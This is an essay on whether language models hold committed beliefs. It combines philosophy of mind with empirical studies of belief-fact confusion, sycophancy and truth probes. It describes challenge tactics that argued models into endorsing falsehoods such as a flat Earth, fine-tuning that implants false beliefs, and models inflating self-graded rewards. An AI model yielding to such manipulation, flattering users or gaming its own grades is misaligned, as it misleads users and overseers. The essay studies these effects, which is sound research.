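In 1982, Gareth Evans considered what a person does when asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war. She thinks about armies and governments, just as she would if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching her own mind for a belief. Roy Edgley had already named this feature of thinking "transparency".

Richard Moran builds on both in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He points out that the two questions are still different, since one is about a person and the other is about the world. Anyone who understands belief knows that the answers can differ, because people can be wrong. But he claims that the same reasons bear on both questions, so a person answers the question about her belief by weighing whatever would justify an answer about the war.

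She could also answer it by observing herself. If she notices that she has filled her cellar with tinned food, she may conclude that she expects a war. Moran calls this a theoretical inquiry because it ends in a description of her state of mind, whereas a deliberative inquiry ends when she forms or endorses an attitude. People sometimes need the theoretical kind, as when someone learns from his own behaviour that he has a prejudice he sincerely rejects. But Moran argues that even perfectly reliable self-observation could not replace deliberation, because someone who could learn her opinion about the war only from evidence about herself would not have made up her mind about it.

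People can therefore fail to achieve transparency. In a reply to the philosopher Josep Corbí, Moran describes it as a norm connecting the two questions. Transparency also affects the explanation of Moore's paradox. Explanations based on assertion account for why it is odd for Ana to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", but Moran notes that the thought would be just as odd if she kept it to herself.

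An adult usually meets this condition, but a dog doesn't, because it never faces the question of what to believe. A language model can easily appear to meet it, since its answers to "Is Madrid the capital of Spain?" and "Do you believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain?" will nearly always agree. But they would also agree if the model had only learned that people who write "Madrid is the capital of Spain" seldom deny believing it.

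A better test would vary two kinds of evidence separately. Suppose a travel agent built on a language model has concluded that the last ferry to an island leaves at six. Researchers could show it a new timetable with a different time, which is evidence about the ferry, or a record of its earlier answers, which is mainly evidence about itself. If the agent deliberates, the timetable should change what it reports believing, and the record should do so only to the extent that it is evidence about the ferry. The agent's plans should change too. If it reports believing the new time but then books a taxi for the old one, it has not made up its mind in Moran's sense.

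### Speaking for oneself

Philip Pettit thinks that people became able to make up their minds by talking to one another. In *Minds that Speak*, Pettit (2019) imagines subjects otherwise like us who acquire a simple language for sharing information. He argues that they would more or less inevitably start to decide what to think, to control their thinking by reasoning according to rules, and to make commitments. He developed the idea in a 2024 book. *Philip Pettit's When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain, 2026) counts that book among the most comprehensive "language-first" accounts of thinking.

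Speaking for oneself leaves fewer excuses than reporting on oneself. If Ana tells a friend that Ben thinks the last ferry leaves at six, and he doesn't, she can say that she misread him. If she says "I think it leaves at six", she can't later say that she misread her own mind, though she can say that she changed it. If she promises to meet her friend at the harbour, she can't use a change of mind as an excuse either. People have a motive to give up these excuses, because doing so makes their word more valuable to others.

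Dogs don't commit themselves in this way, and toddlers do so only in part. A chatbot can write "I think" and "I promise", but it's unclear which excuses it gives up by doing so or what it would lose by breaking its word. As Butlin and Viebahn argued about assertion, losing trust is a sanction only if it is bad for the speaker. It's also unclear who made the promise. A new conversation starts without any memory of it, so there is nothing the user can hold to the promise. An agent with a lasting record of its promises would be a better candidate for commitment, especially if it consulted the record and kept its promises even when breaking them would have earned more reward.

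### Taking on consequences and owing reasons

Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a move in a social practice he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who makes an assertion commits herself to what follows from it and takes on a responsibility to show, if challenged, that she was entitled to make it. If Ana asserts that the last ferry leaves at six, she has to accept that anyone arriving at half past six will be stranded. If her friend asks how she knows, she has to give a reason, such as the timetable, or name someone who can.

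In *Facts norms and normative facts* (2000), Brandom holds that only taking part in this practice counts as applying concepts. A parrot might learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, as reliably as any person. But it doesn't treat "That's coloured" as following from what it squawked, or "That's green" as ruled out, so on Brandom's view it has classified the object without applying the concept of red.

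A language model does much better than the parrot. It will usually accept that red things are coloured, work out who will miss the ferry, and give a reason when asked. But Freedman and Toni compared models' stated reasons with their choices and found that the stated reason may not be the one that led to the choice.

The social half of the condition depends on more than the model. The blog post *Denotation Without Answerability*, by anotherpanacea, discusses a lawyer named Lee, whose brief cited a nonexistent case, *Matter of Bourguignon*. The court could sanction Lee because she had been admitted to the bar and had skipped the checks required of lawyers. A model that invents the same citation holds no such position. anotherpanacea suggests that a model connected to a case database belongs to a larger system that the world can correct, and that the lawyer who uses it remains answerable for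 the result.

Several of these ideas come together in the work of the philosopher B. Scot Rousse. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, lists six capacities that together make a subject answerable for its beliefs:

- guiding itself by the rules of a practice, such as ordering food;
- turning experience into commitments about what is so;
- keeping those commitments over time;
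- noticing when they conflict with one another or with new evidence;
- revising them when they turn out to be mistaken, and being motivated to do so;
- explaining all this to others on request.

Rousse grants that language models adjust their outputs to a conversation with remarkable sophistication. He asks whether a system revises an earlier claim because the claim was mistaken, or only because new input has moved the system into a different state. The travel agent's work would show the difference. If it reads that the last ferry leaves at five and simply writes "five" from then on, the new text may have replaced the old as the strongest influence on its output. If it also moves the taxi, cancels the late lunch and tells the user that its earlier message was wrong, it is treating the first claim as one it made and has to correct.

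### Knowing that one could be mistaken

Davidson, in *Rational Animals*, goes further than the others and claims that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs at all. Notes from the Wired, a site of philosophy notes, gives his best-known illustration. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you reach in and find nothing. You are surprised, which you would not have been without a belief about the coin. This surprise involves noticing that what you believed differs from how things are, and that is itself a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that believing anything requires a stock of beliefs, and that anyone with such a stock must be open to surprises of this kind. He also thought that the concept of belief requires language, because people learn the difference between what someone thinks and what is true by interpreting one another.

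Davidson concluded that animals without language have no beliefs. A university teaching page, *Donald Davidson*, connects this with Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow. Davidson left open whether the way computers come into existence is the only thing that prevents them from being rational.

The weak step in Davidson's argument is its claim about surprise. A dog that finds its bowl empty may search the kitchen and whine, which shows that it expected food. But the dog could react this way by registering a mismatch between what it expected and what it perceives, without also thinking that its expectation was false. Davidson's argument works only if surprise always includes that thought, or if belief requires a kind of surprise that does.

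Even if belief doesn't require some grasp of being mistaken, committed belief plausibly does, because nobody can give up a proposition *because* it was mistaken without that grasp. A person who says "I was sure it was in my pocket" has this grasp. A model can write the same words after a failed search, so researchers need to find out whether it distinguishes what someone believes from what is true.

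### Tests of telling belief from fact

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur et al., 2024) tested this with KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions based on 500 true statements from reference works and a slightly altered, false version of each. In one task, a user says he believes that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, then asks whether he believes it. The correct answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true, but GPT-4o answered that this was impossible to determine. Across 15 models, accuracy was 92.1 percent when the user's belief was true and 54.4 percent when it was false. For false beliefs attributed to a third person, it was 80.7 percent.

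The better results for third persons count against the explanation that the models of 2024 lacked the concept of a false belief. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, think instead that models often check whether the statement is true when the user asked only whether he believes it.

Ten open models received the same 1,000 statements with 18 different expressions in place of "believe". With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" but reversed with "seriously doubt", where accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. One would expect this reversal if the models were fact-checking, since someone who doubts a falsehood is right to doubt it.

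The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify a sample of the reasoning texts. In 43 percent of them, the models mainly checked the statement. When the statement was false, the models reached the right answer in 25 percent of those texts and 76 percent of the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction that either required or forbade it. The table shows average accuracy on false statements.

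| How the user expressed the belief | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain" | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| "vaguely remember" | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| "am 80% confident" | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
| "seriously doubt" | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of the errors in the first row, so the models apparently already had much of the ability. An experiment on the activations gave weaker support for this. When Nguyen and Salim reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the statement while it answered, its accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at judging whether false statements were true fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The other nine models showed little or no clear benefit.

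These results provide little evidence about whether models meet Davidson's condition. The right answer was always yes, so an instruction that merely made models more agreeable would also have raised their scores. The models were open, and the strongest closed models may behave differently. Most importantly, the tests concerned the user's beliefs. A model might keep track of other people's mistakes, as the experiments on story characters suggest some do, without ever treating one of its own claims as possibly false. A closer test would be to have an agent make a claim, let it discover evidence against the claim, and later ask it what it had held and whether that was true.

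### Animals and small children

The main objection to all these conditions is that they exclude too many believers. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing a cat that runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog misses the swerve, paws at the oak and barks up at its branches. Anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, and it's hard to explain the barking otherwise. But the dog can't consider whether to believe this, speak for itself, give reasons or reflect that it may be wrong. Children of two or three also seem to have many beliefs, such as that a toy is in its box, but most children can't reliably say where someone with a false belief will look for a toy until they are about four.

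Davidson accepted the conclusion about animals, partly because nobody can say exactly what the dog believes. The oak may also be the oldest tree in the garden and the tree the dog barked at last week, and there seems to be no answer as to which of these descriptions is part of the dog's belief. This shows that the dog's belief has less definite content than Ana's, but not that the dog has no belief. People's beliefs can be indefinite too, as when a child believes that her father works "in computers".

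Rousse describes a cat that has learned to connect the sound of a tin opener with food. In his view, the cat has representations, and there is something it is like to be the cat as it waits, but it can't ask whether the sound is good evidence that someone is preparing food. Some object that such accounts make belief too intellectual. He replies that people needn't examine their beliefs all the time, as long as they can defend or revise them when something goes wrong or somebody challenges them. This is a good answer for an adult who walks to work out of habit, but it doesn't apply to the cat, which lacks this capacity.

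A better reply is that belief comes in grades. The dog has a functional belief, which guides its behaviour and changes when it sees the cat elsewhere. An adult can also have a committed belief, and a small child is somewhere in between. Pettit's account seems to need this distinction, since his subjects must have minds of some kind before they acquire the language that changes them. Brandom could keep his sharp distinction between creatures that have concepts and those that don't, and still allow that a dog has something simpler. The conditions would then be requirements for a higher grade of belief, and a model that fails them could still believe things as a dog does.

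However, models don't fit neatly on a scale that runs from dogs through toddlers to adults. A child can find her toys long before she can justify a claim about where they are, so when she does give reasons, they draw on beliefs that already guide her actions. A language model learns to produce reasons from text in which people gave them, so it can do well on the verbal parts of commitment even when we don't know whether it has the simpler kind of belief. Because people have beliefs before they can give reasons for them, we can reliably infer belief from the good reasons they give, but the same inference about models needs separate support.

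### Keeping a conclusion one judges unjustified

Commitment seems to require that a believer's judgement about a belief have some authority over it. If Ana decides that she has no good reason to think the ferry leaves at six, she should stop thinking so. Agolli argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) that building this rule into an AI agent can make the agent worse.

In his main example, an agent examines a software library and correctly reasons that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A highly reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator identifies no error, and the agent can't tell that the warning is misleading in this case. In its self-assessment, the agent accepts the warning and judges that its conclusion isn't justified, but it still keeps the conclusion. It is now epistemically akratic, meaning it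 believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief.

Philosophers disagree about what a person should give up. Some think the warning destroys the justification for the conclusion. Michael Titelbaum holds that the person should instead give up the mistaken judgement about justification, and others think that a person can reasonably keep both. Agolli sees a better defence of giving up the conclusion, one that doesn't depend on settling this dispute. If warnings are usually right, an agent that can't recognise the misleading ones does best by heeding them all. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people are normally in this position, because they could recognise a misleading warning only if they were sensitive to whether they had made an undetected error.

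A language model might be sensitive to an error without being able to use that sensitivity when it assesses itself. Agolli therefore distinguishes three relations between a system and a piece of information.

- The system **contains** information that someone could recover by examining its internal states. Hadas Orgad and colleagues found that a probe on one model separated its right answers from its wrong ones with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model itself scored 0.74.
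- The system **uses** information that affects which conclusions it reaches and keeps. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. Below a certain level of confidence, it readily changed its answer after contrary advice, and above that level it abruptly became resistant.
- Information is **available** to self-assessment if it affects the system's judgements about whether its conclusions are justified. The introspection experiments suggest that this access is limited.

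Agolli calls an agent "dissociated" if it uses a signal of whether its reasoning was sound, but its self-assessment has access to neither that signal nor any evidence of how well the agent's choices of what to keep have turned out. No study has shown that a current system is dissociated. The existing experiments measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from unsound reasoning.

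### The thousand warnings

Agolli uses a worked example to show what follows if such agents exist. An agent receives 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate and 100 misleading. Keeping a conclusion from sound reasoning earns one point, keeping one from defective reasoning loses one point, and giving up a conclusion scores zero. An agent that obeys every warning scores 0, and one that ignores them all scores 100 − 900 = −800.

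Now suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the defective ones. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it keeps 95 sound conclusions and 45 defective ones and scores 50, so obeying every warning is no longer the best policy.

The self-assessment can't use this signal, but Agolli gives it a separate cue, such as the result of an imperfect check. It approves a conclusion when the cue is present, because 40 of the 60 conclusions with the cue are sound, and rejects it when the cue is absent, because only 60 of the 940 without it are sound.

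| Agent's signal | Assessment's cue | Sound | Defective | Agent's decision | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 38 | 1 | Keeps | Approves |
| Present | Absent | 57 | 44 | Keeps | Rejects |
| Absent | Present | 2 | 19 | Gives up | Approves |
| Absent | Absent | 3 | 836 | Gives up | Rejects |

Letting the self-assessment veto any conclusion it rejects would lower the agent's score, even though the self-assessment is right in 40 + 880 = 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto changes the outcome only in the second row, where the agent would otherwise have kept 101 conclusions, and the self-assessment is wrong about 57 of those. With the veto, the agent keeps only the 39 conclusions in the first row, and its score falls from 50 to 38 − 1 = 37. The signal and the self-assessment disagree mostly in unusual cases, and the self-assessment's accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't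 show how accurate it is on those.

The result depends on the numbers, as Agolli acknowledges. If keeping a defective conclusion lost two points instead of one, the second row would contribute 57 − 88 = −31, and the veto would improve the score. The developer might be right to use the veto for an agent whose false alarms or missed flaws are very harmful.

The rejected conclusions are still worth checking, since 44 of the 101 are defective, compared with 1 of the 39 approved in the self-assessment. Suppose that the agent also reports its conclusions and that reports are scored in the same way. Suppose too that each check deducts 0.2 points and catches any defect before the agent reports the conclusion. Reporting all 101 rejected conclusions unchecked would earn 57 − 44 = 13 points, while checking them first would earn 57 − 20.2 = 36.8. Checking the approved conclusions would lower their score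 from 37 to 38 − 7.8 = 30.2. The agent therefore does best if it keeps the rejected conclusions in its own reasoning and checks them before reporting them.

### Why forced agreement can do harm

A developer could instead train the agent so that its conclusions and self-assessments agree, but the conflict alone doesn't show which of them is wrong. Agolli contrasts the software agent with an auditing agent that concludes, from two ledger entries with the same identifier, that a company paid an invoice twice. Identifiers in this ledger aren't unique, and the auditing agent correctly assesses its conclusion as unsupported but keeps it anyway. It should give up that conclusion, whereas the software agent needs a better-informed self-assessment.

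Training that rewards agreement doesn't distinguish between these cases. It might teach an agent to drop whatever its self-assessment rejects, or teach the self-assessment to approve whatever the agent keeps, which Agolli calls an echo. The agent gets its reward either way. An echo would also destroy the information that made checking useful, because a self-assessment that always approves can't identify the 101 conclusions that need a second look. If the auditing agent's self-assessment had only recently become able to detect errors of this kind, the conflict would be a sign of progress.

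No experiment has trained a model for this kind of agreement, but Agolli cites related failures in both directions. Jie Huang and colleagues found that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong answers to right ones. David Africa and Hans Ting found that when a model's grades for its own work determined its rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy.

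Agolli proposes that a negative self-assessment should normally trigger scrutiny, and should force the agent to give up a conclusion only if there is evidence that this makes the agent better at telling sound from defective reasoning in the cases where the two conflict. He would also give the self-assessment access to the signal, as one piece of evidence among others, while keeping its independent checks. In the example, the self-assessment would then correctly rate most of the 101 conclusions as sound, and the agent would stop being akratic without giving up any of them.

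### Are the conflicting states beliefs?

A model that writes "the function can be exploited" after one prompt and "my analysis does not justify that conclusion" after another has not shown that it is akratic. It may just have produced two texts. Agolli asks what each state does in the agent's continuing work. To be a belief, the conclusion has to serve as an unconditional premise in further reasoning and guide action. A working hypothesis doesn't, because an agent draws out its consequences only to decide what to check next. The judgement that the conclusion is unjustified has to affect how the agent qualifies its report and whether it asks for verification. (A model that drops a right answer when a user objects isn't akratic either, since it no longer keeps the conclusion.)

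He also proposes an experiment in which researchers would change the internal signal, leave the warning and the evaluator's record alone, and see whether the agent's conclusion changes while its self-assessment stays the same. Then they would change the evaluator's record, leave the signal alone, and look for the opposite pattern. If both predictions held, the agent would have two states with separate grounds, which would be hard to explain as one attitude expressed inconsistently. This would not show that both states are beliefs, since two instruments on a dashboard can also vary independently. Agolli's advice to developers applies whether or not the two states are beliefs.

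His example does show that an agent can track the truth without being answerable for its beliefs. An experienced nurse may be sure that a patient is getting worse, and usually be right, without being able to say what she has noticed. She can answer for her judgement by pointing to her record or by ordering a test. The dissociated agent can order a test but can't point to its record, because its self-assessment has no access to that record. It may have a good reason for keeping the conclusion, but it can't offer that reason to anyone who asks. By Brandom's standard, it fails to meet its obligation to justify the conclusion, and Moran would see an agent divided between a belief it holds and an attitude it can endorse. Yet by Agolli's scoring, the agent does better than one that gives up every conclusion it can't defend.

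### What would count as meeting the conditions

Researchers can test some of the conditions by observing what a system does. The structural conditions concern how its internal states depend on one another, and testing them may require changing those states. The social conditions also depend on how people treat the system, so no test of the model alone could show that it meets them.

| Condition | Source | Kind | What would count as a model meeting it |
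|---|---|---|---|
| Settles what it believes by considering what is true | Moran | Behavioural and structural | New evidence about the ferry changes its answer, its report of its belief and its bookings together |
| Speaks for itself | Pettit | Social | Something that lasts beyond one conversation keeps its word, and is worse off if it doesn't |
| Accepts the consequences of what it asserts | Brandom | Behavioural | It applies the claim in unrelated tasks, and withdraws it if it can't accept what follows |
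| Owes reasons | Brandom | Social and structural | Others can demand its reasons and hold it to them, and its claim really depended on the reasons it gives |
| Grasps that it could be mistaken | Davidson | Behavioural and structural | It distinguishes "I held this" from "this is true" for its own past claims, and looks for the error when an expectation fails |
| Revises a claim because it was wrong | Rousse | Behavioural and structural | It also corrects whatever it had built on the claim, and irrelevant changes in the prompt don't have this effect |
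| Judges its own belief on separate grounds | Agolli | Structural | Researchers can change the belief without changing the judgement, and the judgement without changing the belief |

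## Whether models hold a position under pressure

Suppose Ana has read the timetable and tells a friend that the last ferry leaves at six. He asks if she is sure, asks again more loudly, and finally says that a real friend would agree that it leaves at five. None of this is evidence about when the ferry leaves, so if she is committed to her answer, she will keep it. But if he shows her a newer timetable that lists the last ferry at five, she should change her mind. Someone who would ignore the newer timetable would seem just as committed during the argument, but would end up with the wrong time.

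| Under mere pressure | When shown good evidence | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the answer | Changes it | Committed |
| Keeps the answer | Keeps it | Stubborn |
| Changes the answer | Changes it | Pliable |
| Changes the answer | Keeps it | Moved only by insistence |

Bayes' theorem makes the difference between pressure and evidence more precise:

odds after = odds before × P(message | claim is true) / P(message | claim is false)

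If Ana is 95 percent sure of six o'clock, her odds are 19 to 1. If a friend asks "Are you sure?" and would ask it equally often whether she was right or wrong, the question multiplies her odds by 1, so they should stay the same. If a timetable that is right nine times out of ten says five, it multiplies her odds by 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. Her odds fall to 19 to 9, which makes her 68 percent sure of six. She should still say six, so keeping an answer despite evidence against it is not always stubborn. If she had started at 80 percent, the same timetable would leave her at 31 percent, and she should switch.

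Even an empty challenge can be useful if it makes someone check again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) measures both effects by asking models four-option questions, challenging each answer without giving a reason, and recording the final answer. Let k be the share of right answers that a model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. If the model was right on a share a of the questions, the challenge improves its accuracy when:

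a < c / (c + k)

If a model under pressure abandons 20 percent of its right answers (k = 0.2) and corrects 30 percent of its wrong ones (c = 0.3), pressure lowers its accuracy only when it starts above a threshold of 0.6. A model that starts at 50 percent improves to 55 percent, while one that starts at 90 percent falls to 75 percent. Whether accuracy rises or falls also depends on how long a reply the model can write before it gives its final answer. A study that counts only abandoned right answers would leave out the corrections, and a model that never changes its answer would score best.

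### Arguing models out of basic facts

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models would give up facts that hardly anyone doubts. It looked for something like Ludwig Wittgenstein's hinge propositions, such as "I have hands", which people take for granted when they investigate anything else. The test used five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5.

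They tested eight models released by October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models began by rejecting the falsehoods, often in strong terms. The researchers then used four kinds of challenge:

- Epistemic challenges denied that the model knew anything, since it had only learned patterns from data it couldn't check.
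- Relational challenges asked the model to put its trust in the user above the facts.
- Concession exploitation used a small admission by the model to demand a larger one.
- Meta-argumentative challenges criticised the way the model was arguing instead of answering its arguments.

None of them offered evidence about the Earth, the Moon or Spain. A model capitulated if it endorsed the falsehood or explicitly suspended judgement about the truth. According to the October 2026 version, a model has not capitulated if it admits it can't be certain but still affirms that the Earth is round, or if it discusses a flat Earth as a hypothesis. The researchers held five separate conversations for each model and proposition, and counted a capitulation if the model gave in during any of them.

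Relational challenges were enough to make all eight of the 2025 models give up their positions. Some of the 2026 models held theirs, so the researchers tried sceptical arguments about knowledge and then criticised how the models argued. Every model that had held out eventually gave in.

In a supplement on newer models that Sokol and colleagues released in March, GPT-5 mini capitulated on all five propositions, while GPT-5.2 capitulated on none in 65 turns of conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out the manipulation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended one conversation. These results presumably come from the standard challenges, before the longer arguments that, according to the paper, eventually swayed every model.

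The supplement also describes a conversation in which the researchers had given GPT-5.2 a "friendly" personality. After a long philosophical argument and some personal attacks, the model agreed that it could not verify its training. It said that it had no justified degree of belief that the Moon landing happened and gave 50 percent to represent withholding judgement, but it never said that the landing was fake.

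### Why the conclusion became narrower

The first version of the paper concluded that none of the models had genuine core commitments and that they all lacked a key component of human cognition. The October version, based on the same experiment, claims only that the researchers found a way to make the models they tested give up their positions. It also acknowledges several limits on what the experiment can support.

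The study counts giving way once the same as giving way five times, so the results don't show how often a model gives way. The researchers also adapted their arguments to the model's replies and used just one proposition per subject, so they can't tell whether models hold their positions more firmly in arithmetic than in geography. The first version of the paper said that the order of the challenges made no difference, although the researchers had used only one order, and the revision leaves this question open.

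The comparison with people was the weakest part of the original conclusion. Sokol and colleagues argued that people protect their core beliefs, making up excuses if necessary, but they did not test any people in the same conversations. They also took one model's detailed description of life on a flat Earth as a sign that its change of view had spread, as a human belief would. They now say the model could also have given such a description while only supposing that the Earth is flat, which matches what Nichols and Stich said about children at a pretend tea party.

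Even a perfect score on this test would not have established commitment, because a model that never gave up a proposition for any reason would also pass. Hinge propositions are meant to be nearly immune to evidence, whereas a committed belief, as defined here, has to be open to it. Failing the test is still evidence against commitment, because a committed believer should not give up a belief about the shape of the Earth for the sake of a friendship.

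Sceptical arguments are harder to classify because they are reasons of a kind, but a model that can't answer one may still be justified in keeping its belief. G. E. Moore replied to such arguments by saying he was more certain that he was holding a pencil than he was of any of their premises. In terms of Bayes' theorem, a clever argument for an absurd conclusion is better evidence of a hidden mistake than of the conclusion. GPT-5.2, in its friendly persona, treated the sceptic's premises as more certain than the Moon landing, which Moore would have considered unreasonable.

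The newest models in the study are from February 2026, so it doesn't show how later models such as GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5 would respond to the same challenges. They may not do as badly, given the improvement over four months.

### Yielding in words and losing a belief

People also say things they don't believe. A suspect may sign a false confession after a night of questioning because he wants to go home. A few such suspects come to believe they are guilty, but most know they aren't, and we can't tell which from the signature. Similarly, a student may concede in a seminar that she can't prove the Earth is round, but still book a flight whose route makes sense only if it is.

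Some of the capitulations look more like acceptance than belief. DeepSeek Reasoner agreed to work from the user's perspective, but described the results as commitments within the dialogue, not claims about the world. The supplement marks this reply as a capitulation. GPT-5.2 offered to assume for the sake of argument that the Earth is flat but refused to affirm it as fact, and the supplement marks that as resistance. These replies differ less than the labels suggest, although DeepSeek Reasoner later stated without qualification that the Earth is flat.

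Gemini 3 Pro stated that evolution is false, then retracted the claim when the user pressed it to repeat it. It said it had been trying to fit in with the user's framework. This explanation is also generated text, so it may not describe what happened. But the retraction is what we would expect if the model had endorsed the claim to go along with the user.

A better test would check whether the agreement affects the model's later answers. Researchers could get a model to agree that the Earth is flat, then ask it to estimate the flying time from Santiago to Sydney, two cities that the usual flat-Earth map puts near opposite edges of the disc. If it gives the real flying time, its agreement has not changed an answer that depends on the Earth's shape. If it gives a much longer time, it may still be only supposing that the Earth is flat, so the researchers would also have to tell it to stop pretending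 and ask again.

So giving way under pressure is weak evidence that a model lacks a functional belief about the Earth. It is better evidence that the model lacks commitment, since commitment includes standing by a claim in conversation. The suspect had something to gain by giving way, but the most obvious explanation for a model doing so is that training rewarded agreement with users.

If models agree with users only to please them, they should agree less when the user won't see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this with two models from Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, and two from OpenAI, the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6. The models answered multiple-choice questions after a user had endorsed a wrong option. The instructions said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader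 would. Both versions said that the score depended only on correctness.

The user's mistake pulled the models' answers toward the wrong option about equally in both conditions. The researchers also checked that the models understood who the audience was and could use this information when it mattered. These results count against the idea that models privately keep the right answer and tell the user something else. They don't rule out that training instilled a habit of agreeing regardless of who is watching.

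### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also check whether a model's internal encoding changes when its answers do. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on yes/no questions and tracked the probes' readings through several conversations, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. In one conversation, the model's side claimed spiritual knowledge of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. In another, it discussed its own consciousness.

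When a user said it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, the first probe's readings for ordinary science questions reversed too. The probe had apparently learned which answer was expected rather than which was true. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained new probes on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that only the facts stayed the same between the two versions.

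Even with these probes, after the conversation about chakras, the probe began scoring false answers on that topic as more factual than true ones. So the conversation had changed the model's internal representations, not only what it said. Readings for unrelated questions, such as whether sound can travel through empty space, stayed roughly the same.

This seems to conflict with Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that playing a historical character hardly changed the readings of a model's truth probe. The framing may explain the difference. Lampinen and colleagues found a much weaker effect when the model read a story clearly presented as science fiction, and a request to play Darwin is also clearly a request for fiction.

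Two other facts make it doubtful that the reversals are changes of belief. The researchers took most of these conversations from other sources and replayed them as though Gemma had produced them, so nobody had persuaded it of anything. When they replayed an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the argument went on. A person listening to a debate usually keeps track of what each speaker thinks without changing sides each time the speaker changes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the encodings may follow the role that the conversation calls for.

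### Facts implanted by training

One drawback of challenging a model's existing knowledge is that nobody knows exactly how the model acquired it. Another approach is to give a model a new "fact" and test how firmly the model holds it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B. It compared three methods: stating the claim persuasively in the prompt, editing the weights that connect particular concepts, and fine-tuning on tens of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true.

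They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. Each can be illustrated with one of the claims, that cakes bake best at 450°F rather than 350°F.

To test whether the model used the false claim in distant reasoning, researchers asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A hotter oven wears out sooner, so the claim should affect even the budget.

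Researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistakes in a text that relied on the false claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

*Internal likeness to known facts.* They checked whether truth probes scored the false claim as true and the original fact as false.

| Method | Use in distant reasoning | Survival under challenge | Likeness to known facts |
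|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Mostly | Poor | Passed an ordinary truth probe but not a stricter one |
| Editing particular weights | Rarely | Poor | Little |
| Fine-tuning on documents | Mostly | Good for plausible claims | Passed the ordinary probe; only the most plausible claims passed the stricter one |

The prompted model used the false claim in its work and even passed the ordinary probe, but it often dropped the claim when challenged. Anyone who had only seen it design the oven would have been misled into thinking it believed the 450°F claim.

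Fine-tuning worked best for claims that little in the model's earlier training contradicted, such as an invented news event from after that training ended. It worked worst for claims that conflict with basic knowledge. One model learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law, instead of the true inverse square law, and used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that relied on the same law, it identified the law as false. Its view changed between the two tasks, so the implanted claim resembles the premise of an exercise more than a belief.

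The stricter probe tested whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. In a smaller model, it detected most of the falsehoods but missed all the invented recent events and three of the five false claims about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues point out that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods. For example, the invented documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

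For plausible claims, fine-tuning produces states that meet several conditions for belief, but it is less clear whether they are committed beliefs. In the four-turn debate, the second model argued for the truth and pointed out real contradictions, yet the fine-tuned model often kept its position and tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning didn't help either. A version of Qwen3 32B considered both 350°F and 450°F, acknowledged that the lower temperature was the usual advice, and still chose the higher one. A high score for survival under challenge could therefore mean that the model fails to respond to good counterarguments.

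The model's resistance may still have been reasonable, given the evidence it had. Its training contained thousands of documents that gave the temperature as 450°F, and a person who had read that many cookbooks would not give in after a short debate. Unlike the model, though, a person could also test the temperature by baking a cake. To distinguish commitment from stubbornness, researchers would have to give the model evidence that ought to outweigh those documents, such as the results of its own baking trials.

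Llama defended a false baking temperature while newer, more advanced models gave up 2 + 2 = 4, perhaps because the two studies applied different kinds of pressure. Slocum and colleagues' debater argued about the claim itself, whereas the most effective arguments against the newer models concerned their right to claim knowledge at all. Llama might have given up the false temperature quickly if asked how it could know anything about baking.

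### Facts implanted through the prompt

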